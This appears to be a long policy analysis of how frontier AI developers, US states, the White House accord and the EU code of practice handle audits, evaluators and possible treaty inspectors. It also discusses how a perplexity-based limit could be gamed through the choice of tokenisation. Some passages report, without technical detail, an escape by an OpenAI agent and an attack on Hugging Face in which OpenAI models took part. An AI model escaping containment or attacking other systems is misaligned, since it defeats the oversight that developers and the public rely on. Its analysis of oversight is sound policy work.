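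Developers that publish their perplexity today want it to be low, but a limit would also give those approaching the ceiling a reason to want it high. They could raise it by choosing a harder text or cutting the text into longer tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 80, splitting it into 100 tokens gives a score of 0.8, while splitting it into 80 longer tokens gives 1.0, about as bad as GPT-3.5's score.

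An inspector could avoid most of this by bringing fresh text to each developer, running the test on site and dividing the total by the number of characters. The weights and the company's code would never leave the building, so a foreign inspector could run the test as well as a domestic one. The inspector would still have to make sure that the company had presented its best model rather than an older one, perhaps by using the signed codes that confidential-computing chips produce.

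OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer perplexity as the measure. It knows what its models could do at each score, so it would enter talks about the first limit better informed than anyone else. A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on compute, would also leave it free to buy as many chips as it liked. But OpenAI also published its scores and listed the measure's faults, which it had no need to do if it only wanted a convenient measure.

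### Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

The other large developers have been much less specific. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September plan. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of the self-improvement that worries Amodei. Supporting coordinated pacing doesn't oblige Google to slow down before its competitors do, so the releases don't contradict Hassabis, but they show how little his support required of the company.

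Elon Musk, who leads xAI, posted that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A verifier could check a limit on public releases from outside by watching what companies release, but the limit would not cover models that a company uses privately to build their successors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

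Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that people must not agree to hand society over to AI, but his statement does not commit Meta to accepting any limits or inspectors. Microsoft went further in 2023, when it proposed licences for developers and data centres. Google, Meta and xAI were among the six signatories of the White House accord in September, but Microsoft was not. The accord doesn't compel anyone to do anything, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

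### Whom the companies would let in

The detailed proposals differ most in who would do the checking:

| Proposal | What the checker would examine | Who would check | What would bind rivals | Access for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Systems above a threshold of capability or compute | An international authority | The authority's powers | Yes |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Models above a compute threshold, for four risks | An American agency or private testers it authorises | Federal law | None proposed |
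| Amodei, September 2026 | Safety practices, incidents and training | Embedded evaluators such as METR | Voluntary standards, then law | None proposed; governments would talk to China |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The same, plus waiting periods and capability levels | An agency, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | Federal law | None proposed; talks with China continue |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Perplexity, other tests and monitorability | Nobody named | An agreement among labs | Not addressed |

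Some foreign organizations already have access to American developers' models. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, was founded in London. The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release in 2024. But the companies invited these testers and could stop inviting them, and Britain is an American ally. A treaty inspector would have a right to access, and might come from a country that Anthropic refuses to sell to.

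Even the domestic scheme has few people to staff it. Participants in *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, thought that METR had something like a monopoly on trust and that the federal testing centre had only about $10 million. That would pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 each. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept an international inspectorate made up of former METR staff.

### The case that the companies are helping themselves

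Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing to go public and was reportedly telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. It listed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion. A warning that a product is almost too powerful can also advertise it. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that rules only labs with large legal teams can afford to follow would let the leaders shut out newcomers.

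The dates do not settle the first charge. Part 2 appeared 11 days after the listing, too late to help sell those shares. But if a company expected news of a delay to lower its share price, it would also have waited until after the sale to publish.

Whether the proposals would preserve the leaders' advantage depends on the rule. Mandatory testing, auditing and resident evaluators would favour the leaders, because much of the cost is fixed. The 60-to-90-day waiting period would narrow their advantage if Congress wrote it like Anthropic's own 14-day version. That version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a rival that was catching up could start using its new model immediately. A company that cared only about its lead would therefore ask for the audits but not the waiting period.

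The charge is much stronger where China is concerned, because Amodei says openly that he wants the United States to stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also asked Congress to pass the three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment in the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. The act's checks apply to Nvidia's foreign customers and cost Anthropic nothing.

### The cost of pausing alone

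Amodei replies that a pause would set a developer back against its rivals unless they are bound too. In Part 2 he calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival and about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese developer.

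These numbers suggest that a developer's most urgent need is a law that binds its American competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports that conclusion. It estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy methods, train on the outputs of American models or otherwise learn from the leaders. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have fewer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. American developers would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

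The estimates are rough, and the gap could close for other reasons, such as better Chinese chips. But if the estimates are about right, China is a weaker excuse for doing nothing than American companies have claimed, and a developer could accept strict rules at home without waiting for a treaty. That strengthens the case for domestic regulation, but it also removes one of the developers' reasons to press for inspections in China.

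### Words and acts

Readers can judge developers by decisions in which a sincere company and a self-interested one would choose differently, several of which have already come up, instead of taking either side's word.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of its sincerity, since no law required it and Google was releasing models in the meantime. The best evidence against is its draft federal bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. After the draft leaked in October, one of the company's senior lobbyists publicly promised to revise it, and by November Amodei was opposing a broad override. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended the company by arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is taking place in public (UA.News summarises both sides). But the draft bill was private until someone leaked it, so it is a poor example for his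 case. The company may simply have changed its mind after hearing the objections.

Both developers have only partly kept their promise on evaluators. Mowshowitz attributes this to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to protect. Anthropic's reservations seem to have come from its experience with METR, as the chemical companies' reservations came from their trial inspections. That makes them more credible than objections raised in advance. It also makes them more likely to come up again in treaty talks, where the inspectors would be less welcome than METR.

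OpenAI's September pause is harder to judge because it followed an embarrassing escape by one of its agents, and the company might have paused for legal or reputational reasons alone. Publishing the perplexity scores is clearer evidence because nobody had demanded them.

Developers' positions on the details of future rules would be better evidence of their motives. A developer that wanted safety more than protection from competitors should accept a high size threshold, let somebody else choose and pay its evaluators, and support the waiting period even while it leads. A developer that wanted a treaty should also be willing to say which of its own records a foreign inspector could see, provided that its Chinese competitors did the same. An earlier test will come in January. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if he is not satisfied, and METR's staff at Anthropic would be able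 to see whether a large run had started.

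## Audit laws and the voluntary accord in the United States

AI companies would resist a treaty inspector more than any American auditor, so their response to audits at home gives a rough idea of the least resistance a treaty would meet. State legislators have tried to require outside audits of frontier developers since 2024. California dropped the requirement in 2025 to satisfy opponents. Illinois adopted it in July 2026, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September those two companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that also calls for audits but leaves each company to arrange its own.

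### How California lost its audits

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Newsom vetoed it that September because he thought it too broad to be effective, according to Government Technology.

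In 2025 Wiener introduced the narrower SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The July version still included yearly audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the delay would give a very young auditing industry time to grow. Each developer would have hired its own auditor, who could have seen any materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The results would have gone to the state's attorney general.

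By September, legislators had removed the audits from SB 53. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists this among more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.

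Public records seldom connect a bill's cuts to its opponents this plainly, though the list does not match particular cuts to particular companies. Most of the opponents on record were trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. Gizmodo reported that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to associations that opposed the bill. Accounts of OpenAI's role differ. Government Technology named OpenAI and Meta among the largest and most vocal opponents and mentioned a letter OpenAI sent to Newsom, while Gizmodo described OpenAI as signalling its opposition without naming SB 53.

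Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before the legislature passed it, probably after the bill had lost its audit requirement. This was less of a retreat than it looks, because in 2024 the company had called for outside testing of AI models but warned that nobody yet knew what standards would work, and that industry, government and academics should develop them by trial. After Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson called it a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if the state implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE (2025)).

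The committee's later study, *SB 813* (2026), found that SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on bias in health care, had also lost audit clauses. Newsom vetoed a third bill, on children's chatbots, that had once contained an audit clause. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

Four trade associations wrote to legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. Auditors had no common procedures, no certificates to prove their competence, no legal duty to keep a client's secrets, and nobody to punish them for negligence. The complaint was accurate, and a company could sincerely refuse to show its training records to an outside auditor on those grounds. But the associations were opposing a bill that would have registered auditors and set minimum standards for them. In 2026 TechNet, one of the four, also opposed a state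 commission that would have written audit standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce, another of the four, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

The Chamber objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance and infrastructure to write standards for all of them. TechNet complained that Ohio and Connecticut were designing different schemes. These are reasonable criticisms of one bill. But the associations argued against audits because the necessary institutions did not exist, and their positions together would have left California with neither audits nor those institutions. A treaty inspectorate would face the same objection in its first years, because nobody can have a record of inspecting AI companies before inspections start.

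### Illinois adopts the audit

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), developers must hire their own independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

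The auditor measures the company partly against a safety framework that the company wrote. The audit report has to describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, list the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the company publishes a summary for the public.

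Otherwise the law is close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for California, New York and Illinois, with similar definitions and thresholds. Illinois therefore adopted the $500 million threshold that California had conceded to its critics, but it requires the audits that California gave up in the same negotiation. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating AI, another protection that California legislators added to SB 53 for the bill's opponents.

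OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois audit bill before the House voted. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations said that the bill formalised several measures that leading labs already followed voluntarily, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. This suggests that the companies can comply. It also means that competitors without such measures have to change more than Anthropic does to meet the law's requirements.

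OpenAI's change of position between 2025 and 2026 may have several causes. The two states had already settled on a template, so a third law of the same kind added little work. Anthropic also supported the bill, and opposing it would have made OpenAI look evasive. OpenAI may also have changed its mind as its models became more capable. It backed the bill before the Hugging Face attack in July, so embarrassment over the attack cannot explain its support.

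### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that create a legal framework for AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, deals with "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state will recognise as competent to assess AI risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of auditors.

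SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its successive versions. The earliest would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version replaced this scheme with the state commission that the trade associations disliked, and the final law has neither.

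The record does not show who asked for these changes. The end of the commission suited the associations, but companies also lost the liability protection, which they might have wanted, so industry lobbying cannot be the whole explanation.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted. By January 2028 a state agency has to publish criteria for recognising verifiers. A verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to engage a verifier to release a model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark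 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

AB 1405 is stricter with auditors than SB 813 is with companies. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not check their own earlier work or seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must keep their evidence for ten years and describe in the audit report any gaps in the information or access they received. This could leave a written record if a company withheld something, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law gives the state no copy.

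Legislators weakened the bill as well. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes earlier versions that would have started registration in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after auditing it. The enacted ban ends with the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired by OpenAI soon afterward has a reason to be lenient. Even the original 12 months was short compared with the five years that analysts of the chemical treaty wanted inspectors to wait before taking industry jobs.

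Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them a few hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. These endorsements are weak evidence of how either company would treat an inspector, because the bills impose no duty on them. Their support for the Illinois audits is more informative because the audits will cost them money and could produce embarrassing findings.

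### Who hires the auditor

In every one of these measures the company chooses its own auditor. They differ mainly in what the auditor can demand and in who reads the result:

| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | What the auditor may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Yes, yearly from 2030 | Anything reasonably necessary | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, in law | Yes, yearly | Anything reasonably necessary | State officials; public summary |
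| California SB 813, in law | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| California AB 1405, in law | No | Not specified, but the auditor must report gaps | The audited company |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Unredacted materials, staff and records | A federal centre |
| White House accord | No | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

The federal draft is the *Great American AI Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026. A company would still choose its auditor, but only from organisations that a federal centre had licensed. The centre could withdraw a licence and refer violations to the attorney general, so losing a client would not be an auditor's only risk.

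Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts. Investors accept this because accountants follow settled standards and can lose their licences. AI auditors do not yet have settled standards or licences, and they have so few potential customers that losing one could ruin a small firm. If six developers each buy one audit a year, an auditor with two of them as clients has a third of the market.

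An auditor can depend on a developer in less obvious ways than through a fee. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used for the analysis belonged to the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that this softened METR's findings, which were unflattering. But an investigator that needs money and tools from the company it is investigating can work only as long as that company cooperates.

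Anthropic proposed a remedy in a June 2026 policy framework, which California's committee quotes at length. Governments or a pooled fund would pay evaluators, so that none depended on a single developer. The evaluators would read the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models, and publish a review that said where they disagreed with the company. They could not disclose the models' architecture, cost or size. None of the three state laws includes pooled funding or requires the auditor to publish its own review, so Anthropic has asked for a stricter arrangement than the ones it has endorsed. It could adopt most of this without a law, and it has already done part of it with METR.

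### What the accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page document headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of controls:

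1. Controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

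The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A former official of the committee that screens foreign investments in the United States wrote in Homeland Security News Wire that any government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. By law, the agreements his committee negotiated with companies had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord names no penalty for a company that ignores it.

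The accord is a little firmer than this criticism suggests, since it ends by saying that the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Investors or customers could publicly hold a company to that commitment. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so a company can keep its commitment with a superficial audit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards themselves.

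The accord got its deadlines two months later. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and would announce by then a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then (CNA (2026)). These deadlines are the most concrete part of the arrangement, and outsiders can check at least the hiring. Oddly, the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably use.

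### How much of it was new

The blog AI Central argues that every signatory already ran all four layers, and that the accord committed them to less than any of them had publicly demanded. The first claim is mostly right for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had safety teams, outside testers and board oversight before September. It is less certain for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. For a company that had never let an outside auditor examine its controls, hiring one by December 31 would be a real change.

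The second claim is well supported in Anthropic's case. Amodei had called for the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models and for evaluators inside every lab. The accord gives officials no power and keeps the auditor's findings inside the company. After the meeting he said only that ways of dealing with the risks were "still under discussion". Mark Zuckerberg, who had not asked for binding rules, called the accord "a start".

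The president would not have signed anything tougher, so a company that wanted a law could reasonably accept the voluntary accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that Congress was at an impasse. The six companies could still have promised in their own document to publish their audits, but they did not.

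The companies had welcomed voluntary measures before. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). They have supported checks most reliably when they could later withdraw from them, with Illinois the main exception.

### Lobbyists, elections and former colleagues

Companies that lobby Congress must report what they spend. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Nvidia's spending later rose much more steeply as it lobbied on chip exports. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The reports give only a total for each company, so they don't show how much it spent on audits or on any one bill. They also leave out some of the most effective persuasion, such as a widely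 read essay by a chief executive or lunch at the White House.

Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without signing their own names. A legislator who reads an objection from TechNet cannot tell which members wanted it, how strongly, or whether some disagreed. This became more of a problem in 2026, when TechNet was opposing SB 813 a few weeks before the two leading developers endorsed the bill.

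AI companies have split more openly over election spending. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife. It supports candidates who favour a light national framework over state laws, and its early targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's frontier AI law. Meta set up its own committees to back sympathetic state candidates. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

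Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord in September, helped write the company's November proposal for limits on superintelligence, and was a leading donor to a committee that campaigns against an author of a state safety law. His donations are personal and do not bind OpenAI, and it is consistent to want strong federal rules and no state ones. Still, a government that negotiated a treaty with OpenAI's help would want to know which candidates Brockman was paying to elect, since the Senate would have to approve the treaty.

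People also move between the companies and government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who ran safety work at the institute, had led a research team at OpenAI. Governments need such people because few others understand the models, and an international inspectorate would need them for the same reason.

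### The campaign for a single national rule

Many companies say they object less to regulation itself than to different rules in each state. Complying with different state laws does add costs, although California, New York and Illinois have so far kept them low by copying one another. Companies usually propose federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Their gain would depend on what replaces the state laws.

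In 2025 the Trump administration backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers have since shifted their public arguments towards replacing state laws with a federal law that has some substance. By September 2026 Newsom was also asking for national standards (MLex, 2026), while federal legislation remained stalled.

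As long as Congress does nothing, a company can oppose a state bill as a distraction from a needed federal law and avoid having to comply with either. OpenAI made roughly this argument in California in 2024 and 2025. Its support for legislation in Illinois suggests that it has either dropped the argument or decided that a few matching state laws would push Congress to act.

A developer might use the same tactic against national inspections, arguing that only an international agreement would bind its Chinese competitors and then doing little to bring one about. A treaty could also attract companies for the same reason federal law does, since Congress would normally pass a single statute to carry it out and could override state laws.

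### What policy insiders told Wei and colleagues

Kevin Wei and three co-authors studied these channels in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The researchers then counted how many of the interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

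| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture: shaping press coverage | 7 |

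The experts worried mainly that capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The popular charge is instead that AI companies want heavy rules to crush small rivals. SB 53's history fits the experts' concern better, since the documented changes weakened the law and exempted more companies.

Agenda-setting is easier to find in legislative documents than in lobbying reports. When the California committee explained to legislators in July 2026 why outside evaluation mattered, it quoted Anthropic's 2024 position, Amodei's June essay and several paragraphs of Anthropic's framework. Quoting them was not improper, and the proposals were good, but legislators were considering how to check AI companies with the help of text written by one of them.

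The interviews are a good guide to where to look for influence, but they provide little evidence of how much there is. The 17 people were not a random sample, so the fact that 15 of them mentioned agenda-setting does not mean that 88% of policy experts would. It also does not mean that agenda-setting works better than media capture, because people may mention a channel simply because they have seen more of it. An interviewee can report that a company met officials and that a clause later disappeared, but usually cannot know whether the clause would have survived without the meeting. The study is also from before SB 53 and the accord, when OpenAI and Anthropic had much smaller lobbying operations.

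### Who the rules would shut out

According to the blog AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has publicly described the labs' safety campaign as a "moat", a way of locking out competitors through compliance costs. His view carries weight because the Commission enforces consumer protection law and shares responsibility for competition law. The blog makes the same charge on behalf of mid-sized companies, independent researchers and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It warns that Congress could turn the accord into law after the signatories have written the standards and shown that they already comply. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

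Anthropic and OpenAI answer that the laws they support cover only the largest developers and mostly require what responsible ones already do. California and Illinois apply their heaviest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

An H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the compute limit is about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. No university group or ordinary start-up will cross it by accident. A company that adapts another developer's large open model also seems to be exempt, because California's definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends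 to use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois counts both the original training run and later material modifications, which could leave more room for argument about whether such a company is exempt.

The revenue limit also exempts some well-funded young companies. One that has raised a billion dollars and trained a frontier model, but sells only $300 million worth of services a year, does not need an Illinois audit. If an audit cost $3 million (an invented figure), it would take about 0.6% of revenue from a company whose sales had just passed $500 million, and 0.006% from one with sales of $50 billion. The larger company has the advantage, but 0.6% is very unlikely to decide whether the smaller one survives.

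This evidence gives little support to the charge that the state laws protect large developers from smaller competitors. The legislative history also weakens the charge, because opponents of SB 53 got its revenue threshold raised fivefold, and a company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would have wanted it lowered. The charge is stronger against the accord, which has no size threshold and starts from the belief that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely. If Congress wrote the accord's four layers into law without a threshold, a developer with 30 employees would need an internal control team, an external auditor and an independent board committee.

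Large firms could also gain an advantage in the market for audits. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules as meeting its independence standards, which will help the big accounting firms enter a field where they have little experience. Small technical evaluators will have to satisfy the state's rules directly. Under SB 813, engineers from competing developers will sit in the groups that advise on what counts as a competent verifier.

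The revenue limit makes the laws fair to small companies but leaves a gap in safety, because low revenue doesn't make a company's model less dangerous. Treaty negotiators would probably drop the limit and rely on compute, as Baker and colleagues do, since a government could otherwise exempt its most advanced project by putting it in an institute with no sales. The objection that audits protect large companies from smaller rivals would then deserve more weight than it does in Illinois, unless governments paid for the inspections.

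Ferguson's own agency has legal powers to investigate AI companies, which do not choose it as their investigator and cannot end its access. On 30 September, the day after the accord, the Commission disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks. AI Central reports that the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed and how they contained their agents, and that the Commission plans to demand documents and compel testimony from executives.

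The Commission also plans to question METR. The government can evidently make an evaluator disclose company secrets it learned under a private agreement, and a careful company will consider this when deciding what to show its evaluators. Treaty negotiators could reduce the problem by giving inspectors immunity from such demands, as the chemical weapons treaty did for its staff, but the American government could not then question the people who knew most about American companies.

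## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

American developers mostly reacted to audit bills that legislators had drafted, but in Europe they helped write the rules by which a public authority now judges them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but describes many of those duties only broadly. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

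### What the Act requires and what a signature is worth

Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, but the Act exempts some open-source developers from these documentation duties. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026) describes these duties and further ones for models with "systemic risk", which do not get the open-source exemption. Their developers must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and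 Illinois, and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it reaches more companies.

The code is voluntary. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk, as the European Commission explains. The Commission promised signatories "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign must still meet every duty in the Act, but has to find another way to persuade the Commission's AI Office that it complies.

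Legal certainty is valuable because a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Small developers may therefore have even more reason than large ones to follow the code, although the large ones had more say in it.

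### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders contributed, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

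The first draft called for independent experts to test the riskiest models. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge mentions discussions about removing the requirement for outside evaluation, but the final code made it mandatory for signatories of the safety chapter. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

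The second exemption could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are so scarce. The AI Office would have to decide whether a company had really tried to find one or had offered terms that no good evaluator would accept. As in Illinois, the company appoints the evaluator itself.

The evaluation clause also goes further than the Act, which requires developers to test their models but allows the testing to be internal or external, according to its preamble. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, nevertheless told journalists in November 2026 that the Act requires developers to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The regulator now seems to regard a voluntary promise as part of the law. That is good for safety, but a company that feared this had a respectable reason not to sign.

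The documentation rules also changed during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced a single form on which developers could record the required facts about a model, and the final code kept it. The AI Office can request the completed form, but developers do not have to submit it otherwise. The safety chapter is stricter and requires developers to give the office a report on a systemic-risk model's dangers and safeguards by the time they release the model.

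The third draft also dropped the previous version's numerical performance indicators, and the experts warned participants not to expect them back. The experts said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The number of commitments for systemic-risk models fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, but this number is a poor measure of strictness, since the drafters could merge two commitments without weakening either.

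Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The next draft was lighter in some respects. Meta may plausibly have influenced these changes, but the timing does not show that its paper caused any particular cut.

### Who had the drafters' attention

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting of the code by interviewing people involved and analysing lobbying papers. In April 2025 they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews (2025)). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the two groups said had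 privileged access.

Introducing the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts said they would take comments through a survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops". The workshops gave developers a channel of their own. The Act lets the AI Office invite model developers to take part in drawing up the code, and gives campaigners and academics only a supporting role. Somebody has to explain what a training run can practically report, just as the negotiators of the chemical treaty needed manufacturers to explain what a plant could report.

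In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that as drafting neared its end, the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access, including private meetings and an exclusive look at the latest text. Developers may need to explain their technical problems in private, but they do not need to see a draft that other participants can't.

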